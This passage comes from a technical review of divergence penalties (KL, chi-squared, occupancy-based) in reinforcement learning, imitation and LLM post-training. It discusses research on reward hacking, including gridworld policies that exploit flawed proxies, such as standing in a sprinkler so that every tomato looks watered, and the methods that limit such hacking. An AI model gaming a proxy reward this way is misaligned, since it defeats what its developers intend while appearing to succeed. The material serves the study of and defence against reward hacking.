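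Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems. With β = 0.05, k1 in the reward outperformed k3 in the loss on both mathematics tests and college science questions, with average relative improvements of 6% and 19% for Qwen and 16% and 4% for Llama. The same β may not restrain a model equally under two divergences, so part of the gap could reflect the penalty's strength. Smaller values of β also generally gave higher accuracy. When samples came from out-of-date copies of the policy, both k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss stabilised otherwise unstable training.

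Both papers used a reinforcement-learning reward based on checking answers, which leaves less room for hacking than a learned reward. These experiments therefore did not test the mathematical prediction that the forward KL is weak against rare errors.

### An overconfident reference policy

The constraint view assumes that the policy should stay close to the reference policy. In robotics, the reference is often trained by behaviour cloning on a few demonstrations, and it may have learned very little about states outside them. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) found in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* that such policies become more confident in these unfamiliar states, when they should become less confident.

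Their policies choose continuous actions, such as the torques at a robot's joints, from a Gaussian whose mean and variance come from a neural network. Away from the demonstrations, the variance shrank towards zero during training. The KL between a learner with mean μ and standard deviation σ and a reference with μ₀ and σ₀ is

log(σ₀/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ₀)²)/(2σ₀²) − ½.

Suppose the means differ by 0.5 and the learner's variance is 0.01. Reducing the reference variance from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the KL from 12.5 to 128. The gradient grows in the same way, so the penalty pulls the learner towards actions that are probable under the reference but have no good justification.

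To isolate the effect, Rudner and colleagues fixed the reference policy's mean to that of a policy with 60% of the best performance and changed only the variance. As the variance fell from 0.01 to 0.001, the penalty and its gradients exploded, and learning slowed or failed. Even smaller variances caused numerical overflow.

Setting a minimum variance prevents infinite penalties, but it did not solve the problem because it doesn't show the learner where the reference policy lacks data. Using a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data, did solve it. On a task where a simulated hand opens a door, the researchers compared reference policies with the same mean and different variance estimates. Neural-network variances, all with a minimum of about 0.01, led to success rates of at most 20%, while the Gaussian process led to nearly 100%.

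Language models choose from a finite set of tokens, so the same explosion is less likely. If the reference gives a token a probability of one in a million, k1 for that token is at most 13.8, and each further tenfold drop in that probability raises this maximum by only 2.3. But the underlying problem remains, because a strong penalty still keeps the policy close to whatever the reference does on prompts unlike its training data.

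### Correlated proxies

To say when a penalty prevents reward hacking, we need to define a reasonable proxy. Optimising the negative of the true reward would produce terrible behaviour, but we wouldn't call this reward hacking because the proxy was never reasonable. Laidlaw and colleagues require the proxy to have a positive correlation r with the true reward over the state-action pairs that the reference policy visits. The two may disagree by any amount elsewhere. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns a lower true reward than the reference policy.

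A learned reward can qualify as a correlated proxy. If its mean squared error under the reference policy is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, then its correlation r with the true reward is at least 1 − ε. This bound applies more readily to reward models fitted to numerical ratings than to those fitted to comparisons. Comparing two responses to the same prompt gives no information about how scores should differ between prompts, so a model fitted to comparisons could rank every pair correctly and still have a low overall correlation.

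Write ΔR for the learner's gain in average true reward over the reference and ΔR̃ for its gain in the proxy. Let σ_R and σ_R̃ be the two rewards' standard deviations under the reference. The main theorem is

ΔR/σ_R ≥ (1/r) · [ ΔR̃/σ_R̃ − √((1 − r²) χ²) ],

where χ² = Σ (ρ_π − ρ₀)²/ρ₀ is a chi-squared divergence between the occupancy measures of learner and reference. (Its denominator is the reference's occupancy, whereas the chi-squared divergence in the opening table has the learner's.)

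The first term in the bracket is the proxy gain in standard deviations. The second is the most that the proxy's errors could have contributed to that gain. The factor 1 − r² is the share of the proxy's variance that the true reward does not explain, and χ² measures how far the learner has moved, which limits how much it can exploit that share. The proof applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the unexplained part of the proxy. Dividing the difference between the two terms by r converts it into units of true reward.

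Suppose r = 0.8 and the proxy gain is one standard deviation. If χ² = 1, the true reward rises by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5 standard deviations. If χ² = 4, the bound is −0.25, so the policy may be worse than the reference. A weak correlation makes any guarantee hard to obtain. At r = 0.3, the bound is positive only if the proxy gain exceeds 95% of its maximum possible value, which is √χ² standard deviations.

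One objective that follows from the theorem is the proxy reward minus λ√χ², with λ = σ_R̃√(1 − r²). Any policy that scores higher than the reference on this objective must also earn more true reward. Sometimes no such policy exists. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases where another policy would improve both the proxy and the true reward, but the bound is never above zero, so optimising it leaves the learner at the reference.

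### Chi-squared against KL

The chi-squared bound needs only the variance of the proxy's errors. The earlier KL bound assumes normally distributed errors and fails if a rare response has an enormous error. In the following example, the reward model wrongly gives a score of 20 to gibberish that the reference produces once in a million samples. The last three columns give the optimal policies under different penalties.

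| Response | Reference | Reward | KL, β = 1 | KL, β = 2.2 | √χ², λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 0 | 0.2% | 84.4% | 0% |
| Good | 10% | 1 | 0.1% | 14.8% | 99.9% |
| Gibberish | 0.0001% | 20 | 99.8% | 0.8% | 0.1% |

A KL penalty strong enough to keep gibberish below 1% also prevents most of the legitimate improvement. The chi-squared penalty allows the improvement and still keeps gibberish rare, because it grows faster as the learner overproduces an output relative to the reference. When the learner produces an output 100 times as often as the reference does, KL weights it by log 100, or 4.6, and chi-squared weights it by about 100.

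The same property could be harmful. If the rare response were an excellent solution that deserved its 20 points, the chi-squared penalty would suppress it just as strongly.

### Actions or occupancies?

Laidlaw and colleagues argue for applying the penalty to occupancies instead of action distributions, except in single-response chatbots, where the two penalties coincide. They base this partly on the proof, mentioned earlier, that no averaged penalty on action distributions can guarantee an improvement.

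The counterexample again depends on a mistake that the learner cannot undo. In one state the true reward is 1 and the proxy is −1, and leaving it leads permanently to a state where these values are reversed. In two other states the rewards agree, which produces the required correlation. The reference policy leaves the good state with a small probability at each step, and the learner leaves with twice that probability. If the reference's probability is 0.01, the KL at each step in the good state is 0.0039. If it is 0.001 and the horizon is ten times as long, the KL per step is 0.00039, but the learner loses almost as much true reward as before. So for any penalty scale fixed in advance, there is an environment where the penalty is too weak.

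The proof depends on averaging the penalty over time. The usual KL penalty is a sum, and by the chain rule it is at least as large as the occupancy KL. Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation distance between two distributions to √(KL/2). If both rewards lie between 0 and 1, it follows that

average true gain ≥ average proxy gain − √(2 × summed KL).

A summed penalty on actions can therefore provide a guarantee, but the guarantee will often be too loose to be useful because it does not account for how well the proxy correlates with the true reward.

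### A discriminator as a safeguard

Laidlaw and colleagues' method, occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO), computes the penalty from the discriminator described earlier, which compares the learner with the reference policy. The discriminator's output d estimates log(ρ_π/ρ₀). The learner trains on the proxy reward minus λd for a KL penalty, or minus λeᵈ/√χ² for a chi-squared penalty, with χ² also estimated from the discriminator. If the reference policy is treated as the expert, −d is the reward that AIRL uses.

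*AMP* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2021) introduced adversarial motion priors, a method of the same form for character animation. It trains a simulated character on a weighted sum of a task reward, such as one for reaching a target, and a style reward. The style reward comes from a discriminator that compares the character's movements with recorded motion clips. The discriminator takes pairs of consecutive states as input, because the clips don't record the forces that produced the motion. With an ideal discriminator, the style reward is 1 − (1 − σ(h))², where h is the log ratio of the recordings' density to the learner's. This rises with h, so it follows the gradient of an f-divergence. Without the style reward, a character may reach its target by flailing in ways that the task reward doesn't penalise.

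Unlike the usual KL penalty, a learned penalty can underestimate the divergence, because the discriminator may not yet have learned to detect a difference. The theorem's guarantee applies only to the true divergence, so the case for ORPO's safety depends partly on experiments.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested it in the traffic simulator and four other environments. In a pandemic simulator, the policy sets lockdown rules and the proxy doesn't penalise their political consequences. In the glucose simulator, the proxy puts too much weight on the price of insulin. The RLHF test uses the two reward models described above. In a small gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler that makes every tomato look watered. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, using the best coefficient for each penalty. Traffic and glucose scores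 are in thousands, and higher is better throughout.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | RLHF | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Action KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Action chi-squared | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| Occupancy KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | (as action) | 6.86 |
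| Occupancy chi-squared | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | (as action) | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Every penalty in the table prevented the worst outcomes. The case for penalising occupancies instead of actions is strongest in the glucose simulator, where action penalties did slightly worse than the reference and occupancy penalties achieved over 80% of the improvement available from training on the true reward. Nearly all of that improvement came from penalising occupancies, since changing from KL to chi-squared added only 1.3. In traffic, an ordinary action KL penalty already achieved about 70% of the available improvement. In the pandemic simulator, even the occupancy chi-squared penalty achieved only about 11%.

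The choice of divergence mattered most in the gridworld. For RLHF, chi-squared's advantage over KL was 0.13, less than the standard deviation of 0.27 among the KL runs, so five runs are weak evidence that chi-squared is better for chatbots.

Penalties on states alone were less reliable. The state-only KL penalty gave the best pandemic result (−10.24), but its traffic runs had a median of −1.34 and a standard deviation of 22.6, so at least one run must have scored far worse than the median.

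Choosing the best coefficient also required the true reward, which a developer would not have. Chi-squared and occupancy penalties reduce this problem because they worked over a wider range of coefficients. But the range for chi-squared extended down to λ = 0.01σ_R̃, and to 0.0001σ_R̃ for RLHF. The coefficient recommended by the theorem is 0.01σ_R̃ only when the correlation is 0.99995, so the guarantee would explain little of any good results near the low end of the range.

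### When no coefficient works

All these penalties rely on the assumption that hacking takes the learner further from the reference than genuine improvement does. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested this assumption in four gridworlds. In each one they trained three policies: a safe reference that learned in a version where hacking was impossible, a hacking policy that learned from the flawed reward, and an oracle that learned from the true reward. They then checked whether any coefficient λ would make the penalised objective rank the oracle above the other two.

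Suppose the flawed reward gives the reference 10 points, the oracle 12 and the hacker 20, and their divergences from the reference are 0, 1 and 3. After the penalty, the oracle scores higher than the reference only if λ is below 2, and higher than the hacker only if λ is above (20 − 12)/(3 − 1) = 4, so no λ makes the oracle score highest. When the hacker earns more of the flawed reward than the oracle, a suitable λ exists only if hacking yields less extra reward per unit of divergence than genuine improvement does. Here hacking yields about 3.3 extra points per unit, compared with 2 for genuine improvement.

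The table gives the percentage of ten training runs in which a suitable λ existed. The trained policies were deterministic, so Opryshko and colleagues added randomness in two ways before measuring occupancies. "Softmax" gives actions with higher estimated values a higher probability, and "5% random" usually takes the best action but occasionally takes a random one.

| Policy and divergence | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
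|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, √χ² | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Softmax, KL | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% random, √χ² | 60 | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| 5% random, KL | 40 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

A suitable coefficient existed in only 42 of the 160 cases, and different runs might need different coefficients. No coefficient was ever suitable in Rocks and Diamonds, where a switch makes worthless rocks appear valuable.

This result gives reason to doubt that a penalty will find the best policy, but less reason to doubt that it can produce a modest improvement. Opryshko and colleagues scored three fixed policies and did not train one with ORPO, which might have found a fourth that beat the reference without hacking the reward. ORPO did improve on its reference in Laidlaw and colleagues' own tomato gridworld. The result also seems to depend heavily on how often each policy visits rare states, because it differed greatly between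 the two ways of adding randomness.

Opryshko and colleagues propose filtering the learner's experiences instead of limiting how far its policy moves. When a new experience brings an unexpected reward, their method trains two temporary copies of the learner, one with that experience and one without. It scores both using the learner's current estimates of reward and value, and discards the experience if the copy trained on it scores lower. Across the four gridworlds and three simulated robots, this method performed about as well as training on the true reward.

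The method does not penalise distance, but it still depends on trusted data because its initial estimates must come from experience without hacking. In Tomato Watering, where a bucket makes every tomato look watered, the method worked only when the researchers also supplied an environment model that tracked the tomatoes' real condition.

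## Whether the direction of KL matters in imitation

Two papers from 2019 reach different conclusions. Ke and colleagues recommend reverse KL when the expert acts in several ways, such as passing a tree on either side, because a learner that covers both routes also hits the tree. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that the important factor was matching the states the expert visits, and their results did not settle whether the direction of KL matters.

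### Learners that have to pick a side

Policies for robots and cars often sample continuous actions, such as a steering angle, from a single Gaussian. Suppose an expert avoids an obstacle straight ahead by steering to −1 or +1 equally often, with a standard deviation of 0.3 around each. The learner is a Gaussian with its standard deviation fixed at 0.3, so only its mean can change. Forward KL is lowest when that mean equals the average of the expert's actions, which is 0 and steers straight at the obstacle. Reverse KL is about 0.69 with the mean at either peak and 3.5 with the mean at 0, so minimising it leads the learner to steer to one side.

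Ke and colleagues first used a bandit, a task with a single decision, to test whether the direction of KL matters. The expert chose actions a and b equally often and avoided c. Of the three candidate learners, A always chose a, B always chose b, and M mixed all three actions. When the researchers computed the exact divergences, reverse KL selected A, while forward KL and Jensen–Shannon selected M.

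If the expert never chooses c, the two KL results follow because A's forward KL and M's reverse KL are both infinite. If M splits its remaining choices equally between a and b, its Jensen–Shannon divergence from the expert is lower than A's whenever it chooses c less than half the time. The divergence behind GAIL can therefore rank a driver who hits the tree 49% of the time above one who always passes safely on the left.

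Their second task was a 3×3 grid with an undesirable centre square, which the expert avoided by going left or right. Each candidate policy had one intended direction in each square, although noise could move it elsewhere. Among all such policies, reverse KL selected one that went right, and the other two divergences selected one that went straight up through the centre. Forward KL heavily penalises a policy that always goes right, because it reaches the left-hand squares only by accident. None of the candidates could choose randomly between left and right at the start. If one could, it would have matched the expert, and the direction of KL would not have mattered.

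These enumerations found the best candidate under each divergence. Ke and colleagues also used their adversarial method to train a policy with continuously adjustable action probabilities on the bandit. The probabilities settled at the following values.

| Divergence | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.77 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| Forward KL | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.22 |

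Reverse KL made the policy slightly safer, reducing the bad action's share from 22% to 17%, but also much less varied, because it almost eliminated b, a good action.

Some of the difference may also come from optimisation. Policies trained on reverse KL typically had a lower Jensen–Shannon divergence from the expert than policies trained on Jensen–Shannon itself. This could not have happened if training had found the best policy for each divergence.

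### Four simulated robots

Ghasemipour and colleagues considered two explanations for why adversarial imitation outperforms behaviour cloning: adversarial methods might benefit from matching the expert's states as well as its actions, or from using more mode-seeking divergences. They intended FAIRL to separate these explanations by combining AIRL's comparison of states with the forward KL of behaviour cloning. If the direction of the KL were the main cause, FAIRL should do about as badly as behaviour cloning.

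They trained experts by reinforcement learning on four simulated robots and gave the learners 4, 16 or 32 recorded runs, keeping only every 20th step. The table gives average returns over three training runs, with each policy taking its most probable action. It also includes DAgger, an interactive method, for comparison.

| Method | Demonstrations | HalfCheetah | Ant | Walker | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
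| Behaviour cloning | 4 | −62 | 82 | 1,804 | 1,435 |
| Behaviour cloning | 16 | 641 | 258 | 656 | 2,543 |
| Behaviour cloning | 32 | 872 | 147 | 726 | 2,253 |
| AIRL | 4 | 8,043 | 6,024 | 3,979 | 3,393 |
| AIRL | 16 | 8,132 | 5,811 | 4,499 | 3,417 |
| AIRL | 32 | 8,347 | 5,984 | 4,433 | 3,425 |
| FAIRL | 4 | 7,924 | 6,607 | 4,297 | 3,379 |
| FAIRL | 16 | 8,275 | 6,267 | 4,824 | 3,429 |
| FAIRL | 32 | 8,302 | 6,365 | 4,807 | 3,428 |
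| DAgger | Interactive | 8,418 | 6,978 | 4,874 | 3,460 |

FAIRL performed about as well as AIRL and far better than behaviour cloning. Ghasemipour and colleagues concluded that state matching accounted for most of the advantage. They said the results neither supported nor refuted the mode-seeking hypothesis.

FAIRL scored higher than AIRL in 9 of the 12 comparisons, and in all 12 when the policies sampled their actions at random. This is weak evidence against mode-seeking, because the researchers tuned the two methods over different ranges and reported that either could beat the other with enough tuning. The behaviour-cloning baseline also looks unreliable, because its score on Walker fell from 1,804 to 726 as the number of demonstrations increased from 4 to 32.

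### Does FAIRL test forward KL?

The argument about direction depends on FAIRL being a forward-KL method, but its reward doesn't follow the forward KL's gradient. FAIRL's success therefore can't show that forward KL works once a method compares states.

DAgger provides a better test. The learner acts, the expert supplies the correct actions for the states the learner reached, and the learner trains on them by supervised learning. The loss is a forward KL between action distributions, as in behaviour cloning, but it includes states that the learner visits. DAgger had the highest score on every robot, so forward KL can produce a good imitator. However, it also had much more help from the expert, which labelled the states from each of 200 rounds of 8,000 steps, whereas the other methods had at most 32 thinned-out recordings.

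Behaviour cloning's objective also involves state matching. It minimises a KL between whole trajectories, so a learner that brought the true KL close to zero would match the expert's states too. But with four subsampled demonstrations, a low loss on the recorded states is weak evidence that the true KL is low. AIRL and FAIRL run the learner and observe where its actions lead. The table is good evidence that practising in the environment helps when demonstrations are scarce, but it doesn't show that behaviour cloning has the wrong objective.

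### Why the two papers can both be right

In Ke and colleagues' enumerations, the expert had two separate modes and no candidate could reproduce both. Each expert in Ghasemipour and colleagues' experiments was a single trained policy that sampled its actions from a squashed Gaussian, and the learners had the same architecture. The learners could therefore represent the expert exactly, and its action distribution had no separate peaks within a state, so the direction of KL could matter only through the data and the training process.

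The two results are consistent with each other. A useful further test would pair an expert that has several modes with a learner that can represent all of them. In theory, the best policy would then be the same under either divergence, so any difference would have to come from limited data or imperfect training. Ghasemipour and colleagues said that testing the mode-seeking hypothesis would require experts with several modes.

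### Fine-tuning on expert text

For language models, *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) identifies fine-tuning on example answers with forward KL between distributions over whole responses. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, give the derivation:

KL(π_E ‖ π) = E_expert[log π_E(y)] − E_expert[log π(y)].

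The first term doesn't depend on the learner. The second is the average log probability of the expert's responses, which fine-tuning maximises one token at a time.

Reverse KL instead requires the expert's probability for text the learner wrote. A collection of human answers doesn't provide this, so Sun and van der Schaar estimate it with a discriminator and use the logit as the reward, as AIRL does. The discriminator can score complete responses rather than state-action pairs. *Inverse-RLignment* (2024) points out that this is natural for text because the transitions are known and deterministic. On-policy distillation also minimises reverse KL, but takes the probabilities directly from a teacher model.

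Sun and van der Schaar expect the usual mode-covering and mode-seeking behaviour from the two directions of KL. The tree example applies less easily to language models. A Gaussian has only one peak, but a language model can give each of two very different answers half the time, with almost no probability on anything in between. If it fails to match an expert, this is more likely because it can't produce the expert's reasoning or hasn't been trained on enough of it.

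### Does RLHF imitate the chosen responses?

Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF*, extend the comparison to human preferences. They argue that RLHF imitates the distribution of "chosen" responses (the preferred one in each pair) in two steps. Fitting the reward model minimises the forward KL from this distribution to π₀ exp(r)/Z. Reinforcement learning then minimises the reverse KL from the policy to the fitted distribution. They suggest that RLHF outperforms supervised fine-tuning because this final step is mode-seeking.

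The first step is an approximation because it replaces Z, an average over the reference policy's responses, with an average over the two responses in each pair. This can change the target considerably. Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equally often, and raters prefer the first to the second nine times out of ten. If we draw the two responses in each pair independently, half the pairs contain both, a quarter contain the first twice and a quarter contain the second twice. The first response then makes up 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 70% of the chosen responses. But the Bradley–Terry reward gives it odds of 9 to 1, so RLHF's target at β = 1 gives it 90%.

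Choosing the better of two independent samples can at most double a response's probability, while RLHF's target can multiply it by far more. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses and RLHF would therefore give different results even if both reached their targets exactly, so the direction of KL alone can't explain the gap between them.

Xiao and colleagues also propose a method, direct imitation learning (DIL), that aims to minimise reverse KL to the chosen responses without reinforcement learning. It fits the ratio of chosen to reference probabilities, writes that ratio in terms of the policy, and uses the rejected responses as stand-ins for samples from the reference. Llama-3-8B trained with DIL solved 49.0% of the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K benchmark, compared with 46.3% for the supervised model that training started from and 38.7% for direct preference optimisation.

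These results don't isolate direction either. One variant of DIL minimises

−E_chosen[log(π/π₀)] + E₀[π/π₀].

With true samples from the reference policy, the second term always equals 1, leaving only the forward KL that supervised fine-tuning minimises. This variant scored 51.0% on the same test, the highest of the three versions, but it scored the lowest on Mistral-7B. In practice, DIL differs from supervised fine-tuning by also lowering the probability of the rejected responses, which could explain its gains without mode-seeking.

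### A student that cannot match its teacher

Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, argue that realisability decides whether on-policy distillation has an advantage over supervised fine-tuning. They created realisable teachers by training copies of small models with reinforcement learning, then taught the original models to imitate those copies. The tasks were GSM8K, harder competition mathematics, and Countdown, a puzzle where the model combines given numbers to reach a target.

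Supervised fine-tuning matched the teacher on every task, and on-policy distillation improved neither the final accuracy nor the speed of training. This setting is the language-model counterpart of the realisable robot experiments, but it has far more expert data. GSM8K alone has about 7,500 training questions.

Supervised fine-tuning did much worse when the examples came from outside the student's model family. For GSM8K, the outside teacher was DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which solves over 95% of the problems. The student fell well short of that. It also forgot more, with its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, falling by more than 2 points, compared with at most 0.5 points when it learned from the realisable teacher. Zhang and colleagues did not run on-policy distillation with these outside teachers, so they rely on earlier work for the claim that it does better than supervised fine-tuning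 in this setting.

Their theory offers a reason. Suppose a teacher solves a type of problem 99 times out of 100 by a method the student can't use, and the remaining time by a simpler one. The student can use two simple methods but has not learned which is correct. It would need about 100 demonstrations, on average, to see one that helped. If it had access to the teacher's probabilities, it could try both methods and find that the teacher gives one of them 1% and the other zero.

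Zhang and colleagues prove a general version. For some tasks, the reward lost by any method that learns from N demonstrations is at least of order

min(1, C log|Π| / N),

where |Π| is the number of policies available to the student. C is the largest ratio of the best student's probability for a response to the teacher's, which is 100 in the example. This limit concerns information, not the direction of KL. More demonstrations would eventually reveal the right method, and the student could use the teacher's probabilities in objectives other than reverse KL.

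A large divergence from the teacher can also have little effect on accuracy. Zhang and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1-0528 with an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from it, on problems from the AIME mathematics competition. The total variation distance between their distributions of response length alone was about 30%, but their accuracies differed by only 5.5 points.

A student's reward depends on which differences from the teacher remain. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, actions are points on a plane, and any point on or above the horizontal axis earns a reward of 1. The teacher is a Gaussian centred at (−2, 2), and the students are Gaussians of the same shape. One student can move its centre only along the vertical axis, so its closest match to the teacher is centred at (0, 2) and earns the reward 97.7% of the time. Another can move only along the diagonal where both coordinates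 are equal, so its closest match is centred at (0, 0) and earns the reward half the time.

Zhang and colleagues find these matches with reverse KL, but forward KL gives exactly the same ones, even though neither student can represent the teacher. This is because both divergences equal half the squared distance between the centres when the Gaussians have the same shape. The second student does worse because it loses height as it moves horizontally closer to the teacher.

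They turn this into a general condition by splitting the teacher's score for a response into a part proportional to the reward and a remainder. Distillation works well if the student can't increase the remainder much by giving up reward. For instance, a teacher's preference for short answers does little harm if none of the student's good policies can produce them.

To test the condition, they distilled two 7-billion-parameter teachers into the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, with the same reverse-KL method and settings. The student's average accuracy on AIME rose from 25.0% to 32.8% with Skywork-OR1-Math-7B as the teacher, but only to 27.1% with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The theory's estimated limit on lost reward was also lower for Skywork. Some of that agreement is to be expected, because the accuracies and the estimates came from the same training runs. But the 5.7-point gap between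 the students can't come from the direction of KL, which was the same for both.

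## Why KL-regularised fine-tuning loses diversity

Language models usually give less varied answers after reinforcement learning. On reasoning tasks, researchers measure this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Dymetman cites studies in which training raised pass@1 but lowered pass@k for large k, sometimes below the original model's level. A common explanation, given in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) and *Beyond Mode Collapse*, is that KL-regularised training minimises a reverse KL, which is mode-seeking.

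But the direction of KL can change the best policy only if the learner cannot match its target. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) ask whether the target itself is diverse.

Diversity could therefore fall because the target distribution has little variety, because the policy family cannot match the target, or because training does not reach it.

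### A target with little variety

The target is π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z, as derived earlier. In a ratio of two answers' probabilities, Z cancels:

π\*(y₁)/π\*(y₂) = π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂) · exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β).

Suppose the reference policy produces two stories equally often and a reward model scores them 1.0 and 0.9. At β = 0.01, the target distribution favours the first story by e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, the odds are about 10⁴³ to 1. The difference in score might only be noise in the reward model, but it is enough to almost eliminate the second story.

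*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a proof that KL regularisation prevents mode collapse, because the optimal policy gives every response a nonzero probability. The proof is correct, but a nonzero probability can still be too small, say 10⁻⁴³, for the response to appear in practice.

When two answers have equal rewards, as all correct answers do under a pass-or-fail checker, the exponential is 1 and their odds are the same as under the reference policy. If one correct method is 15 times as likely as another under the reference policy, it is also 15 times as likely under the target, whatever the value of β.

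When a rarer answer has a higher reward, β determines which answer the target favours. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, the more common of two good answers has a reward of 0.75 and a log probability of −4.05 under the reference. The rarer one has a reward of 1 and a log probability of −5.95. The target gives them equal probability at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. Their odds stay within 3 to 1 only when β is between about 0.08 and 0.31.

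These formulas explain a loss of diversity much better under graded rewards than under pass-or-fail rewards. With a pass-or-fail reward, the target distribution multiplies the reference model's probability of every correct answer by the same factor, exp(1/β)/Z, which is always above 1. The target's pass@k therefore cannot be lower than the reference model's. If pass@k falls on the training problems, the trained model has not matched the target distribution.

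### The target under a forward-KL penalty

One proposed remedy is to penalise KL(π₀ ‖ π) instead of KL(π ‖ π₀). Leaving out a constant, the objective becomes

Σ π(y) r(y) + β Σ π₀(y) log π(y).

If we raise the probability of y slightly, the objective changes at a rate of r(y) + βπ₀(y)/π(y). At the optimum this rate must be the same for every response, since otherwise we could gain by moving probability from one response to another. Calling the common rate c gives the optimal policy stated earlier:

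π(y) = βπ₀(y)/(c − r(y)),

where c is above the highest reward and makes the probabilities sum to one. As β shrinks, c approaches the highest reward, and the best response takes nearly all the probability. The table gives the odds between the two stories under each penalty.

| β | Reverse-KL penalty | Forward-KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 22,000 to 1 | 20 to 1 |
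| 0.001 | 10⁴³ to 1 | 200 to 1 |

The forward-KL penalty still concentrates the target, but much more slowly. When rewards are equal, it also leaves the reference policy's odds unchanged.

GX-Chen and colleagues also prove that, except in trivial cases, maximising reward with a forward-KL penalty does not follow the gradient of a forward KL to any fixed target. Minimising forward KL to a target encourages a learner to cover the target's modes, but we can't assume that adding a forward-KL penalty to reward maximisation has the same effect.

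### MARA

If the target has too little variety, developers can change the reward to produce a different one. GX-Chen and colleagues' method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), first sets a threshold for a good response. In each batch, it picks as an anchor z the good response that the reference policy finds most probable. Every other good response y then receives the reward

r(z) + β(log π₀(z) − log π₀(y)).

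Substituting the adjusted reward into the target formula gives every good response the same probability, π₀(z) exp(r(z)/β)/Z, where z is the anchor. If the anchor is 15 times as probable as another correct answer under the reference, the rarer answer needs a bonus of only 0.027 at β = 0.01.

In the simplest test, Qwen2.5-3B had to pick 1 or 2 at random and earned a reward of 1 for either. With the ordinary reward, all but one run converged on a single answer, usually 1, which the base model preferred. With MARA, many runs gave both numbers about equally often, and the answers were just as likely to be correct.

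The ordinary target does not fully explain the collapse in this test. Because both numbers earn the same reward, the target keeps the base model's odds between them. A run that stopped giving 2 moved past the target, unless the base model almost never gave 2 to begin with. Any run that settled on 2 moved in the wrong direction.

The researchers also trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended chat with a learned reward. They added MARA to RLOO and compared the result with GRPO and with RLOO alone. A second reward model scored the responses to test prompts.

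| Training | Test reward | Distinct answers | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse-KL penalty | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward-KL penalty | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

MARA clearly did best on reward, but the evidence on diversity is weaker. The standard errors for distinct answers are about 0.25, and every method reduced semantic diversity below the original model's. In two drug-discovery tasks, MARA found 4% to 12% more unique high-scoring molecules than the standard method, but the molecules were no more varied in overall structure.

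MARA's target would be a poor one for text if a model reached it, because it makes all solutions that pass the checker equally likely, and strange solutions far outnumber natural ones. GX-Chen and colleagues note that their change amounts to reducing the KL penalty for high-reward responses. With a learned reward, those may include responses whose scores are wrong, which is the kind of error the penalty was meant to limit. The method is also odd as Bayesian inference, since it adjusts the evidence to cancel the prior.

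*SAGE* (2026) also keeps the reverse KL and changes the target, here by reshaping the reference distribution. It improved both pass@1 and pass@k on mathematics.

### When the policy cannot match the filtered model

As β shrinks, the target for pass-or-fail rewards approaches the reference policy conditioned on passing, which Dymetman calls the filtered model. It gives failing answers zero probability and preserves the relative probabilities of passing answers. Of all distributions that produce only passing answers, the filtered model is closest to the reference in KL.

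Dymetman argues that if a policy family can't represent the filtered model, optimising within that family will not produce something similar. In his example, the reference gives five answers with probabilities 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and only the first three pass. The table compares the filtered model with three alternatives on the usual objective J, the pass rate minus β times the KL from the reference.

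| Policy | Probabilities | Pass rate | J at β = 0.1 | J at β = 0.05 | J at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered model | 0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0 | 100% | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Varied, with errors | 0.19, 0.41, 0.33, 0.03, 0.04 | 93% | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Lopsided | 0.05, 0.05, 0.88, 0.01, 0.01 | 98% | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| One answer | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 100% | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

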